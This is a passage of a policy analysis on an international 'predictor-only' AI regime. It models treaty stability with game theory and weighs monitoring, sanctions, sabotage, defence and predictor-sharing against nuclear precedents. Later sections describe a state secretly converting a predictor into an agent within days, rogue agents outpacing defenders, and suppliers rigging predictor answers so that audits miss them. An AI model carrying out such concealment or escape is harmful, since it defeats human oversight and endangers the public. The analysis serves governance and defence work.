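Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both cooperated.

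Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout while it was under way, and let w be the response window in months. Then

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

If inspectors find the breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ temptation ÷ w

where the temptation is ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so inspectors need to produce 0.0319 findings a month.

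But countries must not lose more from monitoring than they gain from the agreement. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27 for each finding per month. So neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, the shortest window that still deters cheating is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

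After month 18.9 of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and the two governments can no longer sustain the agreement. By month 24, the necessary monitoring would reduce each government's payoff by 1.8, leaving only 0.7, so both would rather race.

Monitoring can deter a breakout without being able to reliably stop one. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The governments in Gan's model stay honest because the 32% chance of getting caught makes cheating no better than cooperating. A leader who valued control more highly, or who misjudged the odds, might still cheat. To limit a breakout at the start to a 10% chance of success, inspectors would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even if both countries paid the most they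 were willing to, such a breakout would succeed about half the time.

### What moves the date

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
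| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never supportable |
| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never supportable |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when a breakout can no longer succeed before the leader's planned restart. Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. In the simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a full pause by 32%, and Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table.

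Rivals with equal computing power have less time because the follower no longer depends on copying the leader, which gets slower as the gap closes. Such a follower needs only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag. An agreement between these rivals could start only if monitoring cost less. At half the baseline cost, the shortest acceptable window falls to 3.45 months, which is just short enough. China is close behind the United States, so these cases may be more relevant than the baseline.

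### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. Gan had no evidence to guide the values for survival and control, and the figures for the follower come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan calls the results conditional on these inputs and doesn't offer them as estimates of how long a treaty would last. Even when cooperation could be sustained, both countries may race because neither expects the other to comply.

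The model also leaves out false findings. It includes the resources used for monitoring but not the military secrets that inspections could reveal. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that the risk of revealing those secrets may be what prevents an agreement.

It is also hard to decide when a lead becomes decisive. Gan counts the follower as the winner once it passes the point where the leader stopped. Yet in the baseline, if the leader waits out the whole 36 months while the follower cheats, the leader still reaches the model's final level of AI first, in month 39.6. The leader's research is much faster, and the follower has nobody left to copy once it is ahead. So the breakout is decisive only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not automatically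 make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the size of the lead.

The date is therefore much less certain than the direction of change. As long as computing power grows during a pause, the time needed for a breakout shrinks, regardless of the payoffs chosen.

### Warning time under a predictor-only regime

The pause in Gan's model freezes all frontier capability. A predictor-only regime would let predictors keep improving, which would give a cheat a better starting point each year. People would also want more chips to run those predictors, and a cheat could use the chips for agents. Warning time could therefore shrink faster than it does in the model.

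More efficient training methods would speed this up. If efficiency tripled each year, which is near the low end of the estimates, and computing power doubled every six months, the effect would be like doubling the number of chips about every 3.3 months. When Gan tested a three-month doubling time, the last supportable date moved from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

Conversion could be even faster. Suppose a government has a predictor that took as much computation to train as Grok 4, and secretly converts it at a military site with 70,000 H100s. If agent training makes up 10% of the finished agent's total training computation, the conversion takes about nine days. To have a 32% chance of noticing within that time, inspectors would need to produce about 1.3 findings a month, more than 20 times what Gan's governments would pay for. The new agent would still need time to gain a decisive advantage,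 so other governments would have longer than nine days to respond. But much of their warning would have to come from watching what the agent did rather than its training.

A cheat who could use only hidden chips would be much slower. Plan A's planners expect to miss 1.5% of chips. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so 1.5% of the chips gives about 12% of the speed. Suppose a task took a country's full programme 12 months, with its stock of chips doubling every six months. The hidden programme would need a little over three years if its own stock doubled as quickly, and almost 12 years if its stock didn't grow. That difference is a strong reason to control the chip factories, although these estimates assume that the cheat starts without a powerful predictor.

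A cap on total chip growth would also make the window shrink more slowly. In Gan's version with equal rivals, if computing power doubles every six months, a window that starts at 12 months shrinks to about 16 days after five years and half a day after ten. If a treaty lets computing power double only every five years, the window is still about six months after ten years and seven weeks after thirty. With Gan's payoffs, cooperation could then be sustained for a little over eight years instead of one.

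But a cap on chips would not stop training methods from improving. A threefold improvement each year has about the same effect as doubling the number of chips every seven and a half months, which is nearly as fast as the growth in Gan's baseline. To keep a useful warning time for thirty years, the regime would have to slow research on training methods as well as chip production, or find a response that works with little warning.

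### Restarting one's own programme

In Gan's model, a government responds to a secret programme by restarting its own paused programme and racing. It will do this only if racing is better than waiting, which is true in the baseline, where the values are 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting. Racing requires no soldiers and damages no one else's property. It also punishes the cheater automatically, by taking away the lead that made cheating worthwhile.

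The more dangerous people believe agents to be, the less credible the threat to restart is. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, a government would rather wait than restart if the risk of catastrophe in a race were above 53%. In the simulation on which Gan bases the model, the risk is 80%. At that level, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of the pause, when safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the agreement can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. The governments most convinced that agents are dangerous would have the strongest reason to join a predictor-only regime, but would find it hardest to persuade a rival that they would restart.

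They might also be unable to restart quickly. In the baseline, if restarting takes more than about 5.1 months, the agreement isn't supportable even at the start, because the 12-month catch-up time then leaves too short a window. After ten years without general agents, a country might have few people who had ever trained one. It could keep a team ready, but that team would also have the skills for a breakout, and rivals would struggle to tell the reserve team from a secret programme. Destroying data centres after a collapse, as Kokotajlo proposes, would slow both the cheat and anyone trying to respond.

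A restart might save the country that was cheated, but it would end the regime, because both countries would then have agents. The regime would probably fail the thirty-year test.

### Sanctions

Sanctions would let the other members punish a cheat without building agents themselves. They could stop selling it chips and chipmaking equipment, freeze its assets or close their markets to it. By Gan's formula, if sanctions took another 1 from the payoff of a cheat caught in time, as much as its whole payoff from a race, the temptation to cheat would fall from 0.383 to 0.247. The shortest acceptable window would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.4, and cooperation would still be supportable in month 24.

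Sanctions deter a country from cheating only if it expects them to happen, and they are costly for the countries that impose them. A government whose factories depend on the cheat's exports may prefer to believe its denials. The members could make the threat more convincing by agreeing on automatic penalties in advance, but these would also fall on a country wrongly judged to have cheated.

Sanctions are slow, too. A programme that already has its chips can run for years without buying more, and a nine-day conversion would be over before most parliaments had met. Smugglers can also get round sanctions, as they have with American chip controls. Sanctions are therefore more useful for deterring a breakout than for stopping one that has begun.

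### Sabotage and attack

Sabotage could stop or delay the programme itself. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend Superintelligence Strategy, a proposal Hendrycks made earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner complete dominance. If every government knows this, none should think such a project worth starting. The proposal calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

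The saboteurs would start small and escalate if the project continued. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model) and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It notes that the threat of sabotage alone might make countries police themselves, and that such a standoff may arise by default.

Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect guide. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

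[I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π

where I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike prevents it. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10%, the prize has to exceed 910. If D doubles, it has to exceed 1,810, so the fear of destruction keeps the peace. In the race for general AI, no retaliation follows, and a country that waits doesn't reduce the risk of disaster because its rival goes ahead anyway. D therefore drops out, and even a terrible expected disaster deters nobody.

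That conclusion depends on the rival going ahead. If both countries stop, waiting makes each safer, which is why Gan's estimated risk of catastrophe falls from 40% to 10%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But fear of disaster supports the regime only while each side believes the other is complying.

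Sabotage is meant to supply the missing threat by stopping the project before it succeeds. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, visible missiles, an obvious culprit and weapons that survive to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal relies on preventing a project rather than retaliating for it, so it doesn't require a known culprit or a surviving arsenal. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

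MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers watch training closely and can restore a saved version if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In role-played AI races, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotage each other, and both continue more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects are highly vulnerable because they need billions of dollars of hardware in huge, hot buildings, and that other states could block the projects' supplies for months or years.

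A three-month delay would have some value for a predictor-only regime, since that could be enough time to organise sanctions or repair defences. But Hendrycks and Khoja's reply applies to large projects. If a programme ran on a few dozen chips in an office, an attacker would have to find the office before bombing it. If the programme ran in a declared data centre, an attack would also destroy the predictors running there for hospitals and laboratories.

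A state considering sabotage also has to know what would justify it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, as one example, a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without people. They argue that a threat can work without an exact trigger, and point out that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. MIRI thinks their trigger comes too late and that a state could approach it in small steps. It prefers earlier triggers that outsiders can see more easily, such as building advanced chip factories or concentrating chips in large data centres. A predictor-only regime could treat an undeclared data centre as such a trigger, but a declared data centre that had begun converting predictors into agents would look the same from outside as one that had not.

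### Escalation and mistaken accusation

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If milder sabotage failed, the attacker would have to give up or risk a general war. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting such a war. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for an ambiguous sign of danger.

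Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They argue that agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and verification would reduce it. This reply is reasonable if states are already racing. Under a predictor-only regime, states would not be racing, at least openly, so an attack based on a mistake could start the conflict that the regime had prevented.

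If inspectors wrongly accused a country in one month out of a hundred, the chance of at least one false accusation over thirty years would be about 97%. Most accusations might well be false. Suppose there is a 5% chance at any time that a rival has a secret programme, and that inspectors would detect it at the rate Gan's deterrence requires at the start, 0.0319 findings a month. With the same rate of false alarms, only about one accusation in seven would be correct.

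The response to a suspected secret programme should depend on how strong the evidence is. A suspicious pattern of electricity use might justify a challenge inspection, and a refusal to admit inspectors might justify stopping chip deliveries. An attack would require much stronger evidence, such as a copy of the agent or several witnesses whose accounts matched. The accused country would also need a quick way to clear itself without exposing embarrassing but legal secrets.

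Checking takes time, and there may be little of it if someone has already converted a predictor into an agent. Members could freeze the suspected site's outside connections while inspectors investigated. Unlike an air strike, a freeze could be reversed if the alarm proved false, and members could pay for the lost business.

### Defence with the help of predictors

A country can defend itself against a secret programme without accusing anyone of running one. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that both make their societies harder to disrupt. His measures include better cybersecurity, protection for power and water supplies, training for the public, and plans for running essential services when part of a system fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026)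 similarly recommends that the United States prepare to withstand rivals' AI and develop ways to counter it, whatever course the technology takes.

Predictors could help defenders by finding software flaws, forecasting which targets an attacker would choose and estimating whether a repair would work. Bengio and colleagues think that Scientist AI could learn to understand dangerous agents, including deceptive ones, and predict their behaviour without acting as an agent itself. Defenders could use these predictions to rehearse attacks and fix the worst weaknesses first.

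In Gan's terms, defence makes a breakout less rewarding. In the baseline, a successful cheat gets all 4 units of control. If the others' defences reduced that to 3, the payoff from an unanswered breakout would fall from 3.2 to 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 from cooperating. Governments would then have no reason to cheat, even without monitoring. The numbers are arbitrary. Defence is especially attractive when warning time is short, because its effect doesn't depend on finding the programme or on a credible threat to restart.

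Resilience would also help against criminals and against agents that nobody controls. RAND argues that it becomes more important as AI risks get more severe and spread more easily between systems, and that in the worst cases it could decide whether a nation survives.

But some of the proposed defences would undermine the regime. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing data centres so that an enemy can't destroy them all, but inspectors need to know where they are. He also wants the United States to keep investing in advanced AI so that it doesn't fall behind, but the regime would limit that investment to predictors and narrow agents. Frelinger and Mueller say they don't aim to restrict AI progress. A regime could adopt their public protections but would have to protect data centres by openly strengthening the buildings and networks. Even this could look threatening, because a well-protected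 site is harder for others to shut down if its owner cheats.

Defence also has to work everywhere, because an attacker needs only one weak hospital or water company. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give defenders time to adapt. But if a conversion produced a much stronger agent within weeks, defenders would have to rely on what they had already prepared.

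### Whether defenders would need a safe agent

Bengio and colleagues think humanity may one day need a safe superintelligent agent for its defence. They expect rogue systems to have large advantages over people because these systems can exchange information very quickly and run many copies at once. A predictor might recognise an attack immediately, but someone would still have to decide how to respond and carry out the response. If a rogue agent breaks into a new network every ten minutes and officials take an hour to approve each response, the officials will keep falling further behind.

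Narrow agents that handle routine defence could close much of that gap. For systems that need more freedom, Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting what they know, what they can do and how far ahead they can plan, with a predictor checking their actions. Such agents would work well against familiar attacks, but less well against an agent that switched from hacking to bribing an employee, because no narrow agent would see the whole attack.

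Defenders would also have advantages. The regime's members would control almost all the chips, power stations and network cables, and a rogue agent needs hardware to run on. The roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents that Plan A might miss in China could run about 1,700 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That many copies would be dangerous, but defenders could run far more predictors and narrow agents against them in the declared data centres. Defenders could also stop any copy they found by cutting off its power, however capable it was. The case for a defensive agent is therefore strongest if the rogue system is much more capable than today's systems, or if it has already spread to ordinary computers that nobody can switch off all at once.

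Somebody would have to build the defensive agent before the emergency. The two research sites that the United States and China might share could run only about 110 copies of a model that size between them, so they would be more useful for studying rogue agents than for fighting them. The members could instead keep a stronger agent switched off and require several governments to agree before anyone started it. But unless they kept training it, it would become outdated as predictors improved, and training it would mean continuing the research that the treaty forbids. They might also release it in response to a false alarm.

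Nobody yet knows how to make such an agent safe, though Scientist AI might help with the research. If the research succeeded, companies and armies would ask why they couldn't use the agent too. An agent strong enough to defeat a rogue superintelligence would probably also give its owner a decisive advantage, so the regime could pass the thirty-year test only if no single government could direct the agent.

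## Offering rivals access to predictors

Besides deterring cheating with sanctions and sabotage, a regime could encourage compliance by offering access to strong predictors to states that give up general agents and admit inspectors. A state that broke the rule would lose access.

The recipient would get help with science and medicine, and its ministries could ask for forecasts of floods and harvests. Its security staff could ask which water company an attacker would target first and whether a planned repair would work. Help with defence is the hardest kind to give a rival, because a flaw in a widely used router also exposes the supplier's hospitals. The supplier would want to repair its own routers before answering questions about such a flaw.

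The offer is worth most to countries that can't train a strong predictor themselves. China can train one, and the regime's rules would allow it, so American predictors would be useful to China only where they are better than its own. The offer might influence Kenya more than China, although a Chinese breakout would be far more dangerous. If the United States and China gave each other access to their best predictors, each would risk losing that access by breaking out.

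### Four forms of access

The supplier could keep the predictor in its own data centre and send answers over the internet. The two sides could instead run a shared facility, perhaps in a neutral country, with computers that start only when each side enters a key. A third option is to put a sealed copy in the recipient's territory, in a locked cabinet whose hardware runs only approved software and stops after 30 days unless the supplier renews its licence. The supplier could also hand over the weights.

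| Form of access | Usefulness to the recipient | Withdrawal | Conversion into an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service | High for hospitals and laboratories, low for secret or offline work | Within minutes | The recipient can attach a scaffold, but the supplier can watch and slow its questions |
| Jointly run facility | High for most work, including some secret work | Within minutes, unless the host seizes the building | Difficult to take the weights while both staffs are present, though a scaffold can still use the answers |
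| Local copy under seal | High, even without an outside connection | When the licence expires, if the seal holds | Easy once the recipient breaks the seal, and nobody abroad would notice a scaffold |
| Full weights | Highest, because the recipient can also retrain the predictor | Impossible | Easiest |

Both an honest recipient and a government planning a breakout would like a local copy, because nobody abroad could read their questions or switch the service off. The cabinet's seal would also have to withstand tampering by a state that holds the cabinet and has years to work on it, and existing chips may not be secure enough for that.

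### Atoms for Peace

The closest precedent is the sharing of civil nuclear technology, though it is only indirect evidence about AI. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) quotes a US government report that found, as early as 1946, that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy need the same industry and technology.

President Eisenhower decided to share the technology anyway. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he used the American lead to offer help with peaceful uses while trying to limit the dangers (O'Keefe 2024, *Chips for Peace*). Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. According to *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown 2012), it was meant to give countries less reason to seek nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check that nobody diverts civil facilities and materials to weapons,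 and its technical cooperation staff help countries use nuclear technology.

Inspection and assistance can conflict. Patrick Roberts, writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, says it isn't clear whether assistance, safety or the prevention of military use should take priority. He also doubts that safeguards would bring a quick enough response if a country diverted material. A predictor-only regime could avoid part of this problem by giving inspection and assistance to separate bodies, so that officials wouldn't have to report customers whose programmes they had spent years helping to build.

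Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives members a right to peaceful nuclear technology. This can include plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, which can also make material for bombs. Miller notes that Iran relied on this right to justify acquiring such technology. If a predictor treaty promised access to "peaceful AI" in equally broad terms, a member could demand a predictor's full weights. Drafters would do better to promise answers of a stated quality and let the supplier choose how to deliver them.

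Nuclear suppliers tightened their terms over time. In the 1970s the United States tried to block exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or to add safeguards to them, and it wholly or partly succeeded. From 1978 it would export nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same condition in 1992, almost forty years after Eisenhower's speech. A predictor-only regime would need such terms from the start, because a supplier can't take back weights it has given away.

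### Whether peaceful help spread the bomb

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether civil nuclear help leads to weapons. He collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed from 1950 to 2000, under which one country gave another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Case studies of India and Pakistan supported this finding, and Fuhrmann concluded that suppliers should reconsider their readiness to help.

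His later book, *Atomic Assistance*, covers American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, the suppliers wanted closer allies, weaker adversaries and better access to oil, and they unintentionally spread weapons technology.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help, which earlier studies had left out. Miller summarises their result as a link between weapons efforts and aid on the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. The agency also helps countries improve food supplies and public health (Davenport, 2022, *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*), and the link with fuel-cycle aid is no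 reason to oppose that work.

Part of these links may come from how suppliers choose recipients. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* used the same agreements and found that countries give nuclear help mainly to strengthen allies and states that share their enemies. It found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guides them. A state with a dangerous neighbour is therefore more likely to attract a supplier, and it is also more likely to want a bomb. Researchers can adjust for threats they can measure, but their data won't include all the danger a government feels.

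Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, went further and argued that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to make weapons. If he is right, such cooperation can either strengthen or weaken that ability, and the average effect across all countries is a poor guide to the effect in a particular one.

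Miller makes the fullest counter-argument. He found that 28 countries operated or were building a power reactor at some time between 1945 and 2009 but never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that did pursue them from 1954 onwards, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began pursuing weapons. In his statistical tests, countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to get them once they had tried.

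Miller accepts that reactors make it technically easier to build a bomb, but thinks two political effects offset this. An energy programme attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, who can watch known buildings, scientists and purchases. It also makes sanctions more painful, because most reactors need imported fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries were running nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

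Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right because they measured different things. Miller counted power reactors, while Fuhrmann counted agreements, and a country can train physicists abroad under an agreement without building a reactor. Together, their results suggest that sharing know-how is risky, and that help is safer when the recipient keeps needing deliveries from abroad.

On that reading, a remote predictor service resembles reactor fuel, because the recipient needs new answers every day and the supplier sees a record of its requests. Full weights resemble an enrichment plant that never runs out of uranium. But if the supplier cut off a remote service, the country would still keep whatever its scientists had learned from the answers. Misusing a predictor might also take far less time than misusing a reactor, because a state with enough chips might turn copied weights into an agent within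 days.

Another danger is that inspectors could concentrate on a country's use of foreign predictors and miss its engineers building an agent from a downloaded open-weight model. The CIA made the same mistake with Iraq. In 1983 it expected any Iraqi bomb to depend on a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq was instead acquiring enrichment technology, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme.

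### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, applies the nuclear bargain to AI. Under his "Chips for Peace" proposal, member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. A state that broke the rules could lose access to AI hardware and software. The threat would be serious because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

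Members could share benefits through subsidised access to AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local experts, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in choosing, partly because some people in poorer countries feel that the IAEA's aid never lived up to its promises. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and keep the model weights or chips it had received. Offering models as a remote service largely avoids this risk, but reserving computing capacity avoids it only if the chips stay outside the recipient's country.

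O'Keefe proposes sharing safe frontier AI in general, which could include agents that meet the safety standards. He builds his plan around the United States and its democratic allies and leaves open whether China would join, but a predictor-only regime would have to include China.

American policy papers from 2025 treat access mainly as a way to win partners. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends sorting countries into tiers for chip exports and using chips as leverage in deals with states that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing. It warns that strict controls would shut American companies out of major markets, while loose ones would let smuggling continue. But chips are a poor reward under a predictor-only regime, because the recipient can use them to train agents and the supplier can't easily get them back.

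The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) comes closer to proposing the access bargain. It recommends helping other countries obtain useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. If this worked, fewer countries would have the hardware for a breakout. But CNAS wants the policy to make the United States the preferred AI partner, and the Chinese government would hardly join a regime to advance that goal.

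### What access could do to the incentives

In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, cooperation is supportable only while the response window is at least as long as a critical window:

critical window = 27 × ln[(breakout − race) ÷ (cooperation − race)] ÷ (cooperation − race)

The words in the formula stand for payoffs, and 27 is the cost of monitoring. The baseline payoffs of 3.2, 1.0 and 2.5, in that order, give 6.89 months. Gan doesn't consider access to predictors, so the figures below are a new calculation with Gan's formula, using an arbitrary value of 0.3 for access.

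Suppose each country gains 0.3 from the other's predictors, so cooperation is worth 2.8. If a country that breaks out loses this benefit, the critical window is 27 × ln(2.2 ÷ 1.8) ÷ 1.8, or 3.01 months. If it keeps the benefit unless inspectors catch it in time, a successful breakout is worth 3.5 and the critical window falls only to 4.93 months. A country that had the predictors' full weights would keep the benefit even after inspectors caught it.

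| When a violator loses access | Critical window if both countries gain 0.3 | Critical window if only the follower gains 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever it breaks out | 3.01 months | 3.61 months |
| Only if inspectors catch it in time | 4.93 months | 5.91 months |
| Never | 5.74 months | 6.89 months |

The numbers in the last column are higher because the leader gains nothing from access and so won't pay for any more monitoring than before. If only the follower benefits and it can never lose the benefit, the critical window stays at 6.89 months, because the benefit gives the follower no reason to comply.

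In the best case, with a critical window of 3.01 months, cooperation could last until month 31.8 of Gan's pause instead of month 18.9. But access could make monitoring more expensive, since inspectors would have to watch how each side used the predictors. If monitoring became 2.3 times as expensive, the critical window would return to 6.89 months, erasing the gain.

A predictor could also help a cheat catch up sooner. If access cut the catch-up time by more than about 28%, it would cancel the fall in the critical window from 6.89 to 4.93 months. Gan's simplest version of the model, with constant research speeds, shows what this would take:

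catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

Here d is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying the leader, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. For a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, u is about 3.9. If a predictor doubled the speed of the follower's own research, u would halve and the catch-up time would fall by 32%, to about 8.2 months. The agreement would therefore end sooner than without the offer.

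The margin is larger in the best case, where the critical window is 3.01 months. The follower's own research would have to become nearly four times as fast before the gain disappeared. Only the improvement over the follower's own predictors counts toward that speedup, so access is safer to offer to a country that already has good ones, though such a country would also value the offer less.

On this calculation, a remote service or a joint facility is better than copies that the recipient can keep. The calculation also depends on the recipient expecting good answers for as long as it complies, and a rival may well doubt that it would get them.

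### Whether a rival would believe the answers

A supplier could rig a predictor to give a rival false forecasts, such as that an attack would fail or that a promising battery wouldn't work. The rival could check old forecasts, since about 700 of every 1,000 events given a 70% chance should have happened. This would reveal a predictor that was generally bad, but not one that was accurate about rainfall but rigged on questions about war. If one question in 10,000 had a rigged answer, a random test of 300 questions would have only a 3% chance of including one. The rival could focus its tests on sensitive subjects, but often nobody knows the right answers to those questions yet.

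Scientist AI's lack of memory would help here, because the same question should get the same answer whoever asks it. China could send a question in its own name and have a company in Brazil send an identical one. Different answers would suggest the supplier was treating customers differently. But the comparison wouldn't expose a false answer that the supplier gave everybody.

Joint training would deal with that better. Both sides would inspect the data, agree on the starting assumptions and rerun parts of the training to confirm that the agreed code produced the weights. Scientist AI's design should make it easier to agree on the data, because a newspaper report enters the dataset only as a claim the newspaper made. American and Chinese officials could include each other's newspapers without first agreeing which were right. They might still argue over the starting assumptions, and each side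 would learn the other's training methods.

An open audit would let countries outside the project look for tampering too. A researcher in Nairobi could search the published code for a rule that changed answers about her government. She would also need proof that her answers came from the audited predictor, which would require secure chips or trusted observers at the data centre. The supplier might still hold back the methods that make training cheaper.

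### The fear of losing access

A hospital system that had relied on a foreign predictor for ten years would suffer if the supplier cut it off over a trade dispute. Countries that don't make their own nuclear fuel face a similar risk, and governments have proposed guarantees of supply for them, called fuel assurances. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes numerous such proposals and American efforts to limit the spread of fuel-making plants.

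Buying from several suppliers would make a sudden loss of access less likely. If each of three suppliers had a 10% chance of cutting off a customer in a given decade, and they decided independently, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a thousand. But allies don't decide independently, so a customer would want at least one supplier from outside the American alliance. It could also compare the suppliers' answers, although predictors trained on the same data might make the same mistakes.

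Miller cites research suggesting that nuclear suppliers may weaken their export standards when they compete for customers. An AI company that was losing customers might likewise offer sealed copies of its predictor, then copies with looser seals, then the weights themselves. The regime would need one set of export rules for all suppliers, and suppliers would have to agree to cut off a proven violator together.

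The supplier's power to withdraw access also makes the offer a deterrent. A long appeal would protect an innocent customer, but it would let a guilty one keep using the predictor while it finished its agent. The regime could let a panel on which no supplier had a majority decide whether to withdraw access. The panel could suspend military and research use within days but keep medical answers available, because few governments would want to punish patients. Access to medical answers would then do little to deter a breakout, since the violator would keep it.

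### Who reads the questions

A foreign supplier could learn a lot from a country's questions. If a navy asked how a strait's currents would affect mines in March, the supplier would learn the place and the month. The navy could hide the real question among 99 false ones, but it would have to pay for all 100 answers, and a good analyst might still identify the real question.

A joint facility could process encrypted questions on secure chips, so that neither country's staff could read the other country's questions. Joint training and open audits wouldn't give this protection, since they show how developers built the predictor, not who sees the questions sent to it. A country could also split its questions among several suppliers so that none saw them all, but then no supplier would see enough to recognise an agent.

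Private questions therefore make an agent easier to hide. A regime could limit this risk by allowing privacy only for questions sent in bulk lists, which are of little use to an agent, and by capping how many lists a customer could send each week. Customers who wanted to ask questions step by step would have to accept monitoring. Armies would probably use the private service for planning and their own predictors for anything urgent, so foreign access would matter least to them in a war.

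## Estimating how long the regime would hold

Inspections, sanctions and access to predictors could each make the regime less likely to fail in any one year. To judge whether it would last, a forecaster has to convert that yearly chance into a chance for the whole thirty years. If the yearly chance of failure is p and it never changes, then

chance of lasting thirty years = (1 − p)^30

If the regime has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years. At 5% a year the chance falls to 21%, and at 10% it falls to 4%. An even chance of lasting thirty years requires a yearly risk of about 2.3%, and a 90% chance requires about 0.35%. An adviser who says the regime will "almost certainly" survive next year could mean a risk of 1% or 5%, so the phrase is little help with a thirty-year decision.

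Failure here means failing the thirty-year test, so minor violations don't count. The calculation assumes that governments have already adopted the regime. If the chance of adoption were 10% and the chance of the regime then lasting were 20%, the chance of both would be 2%.

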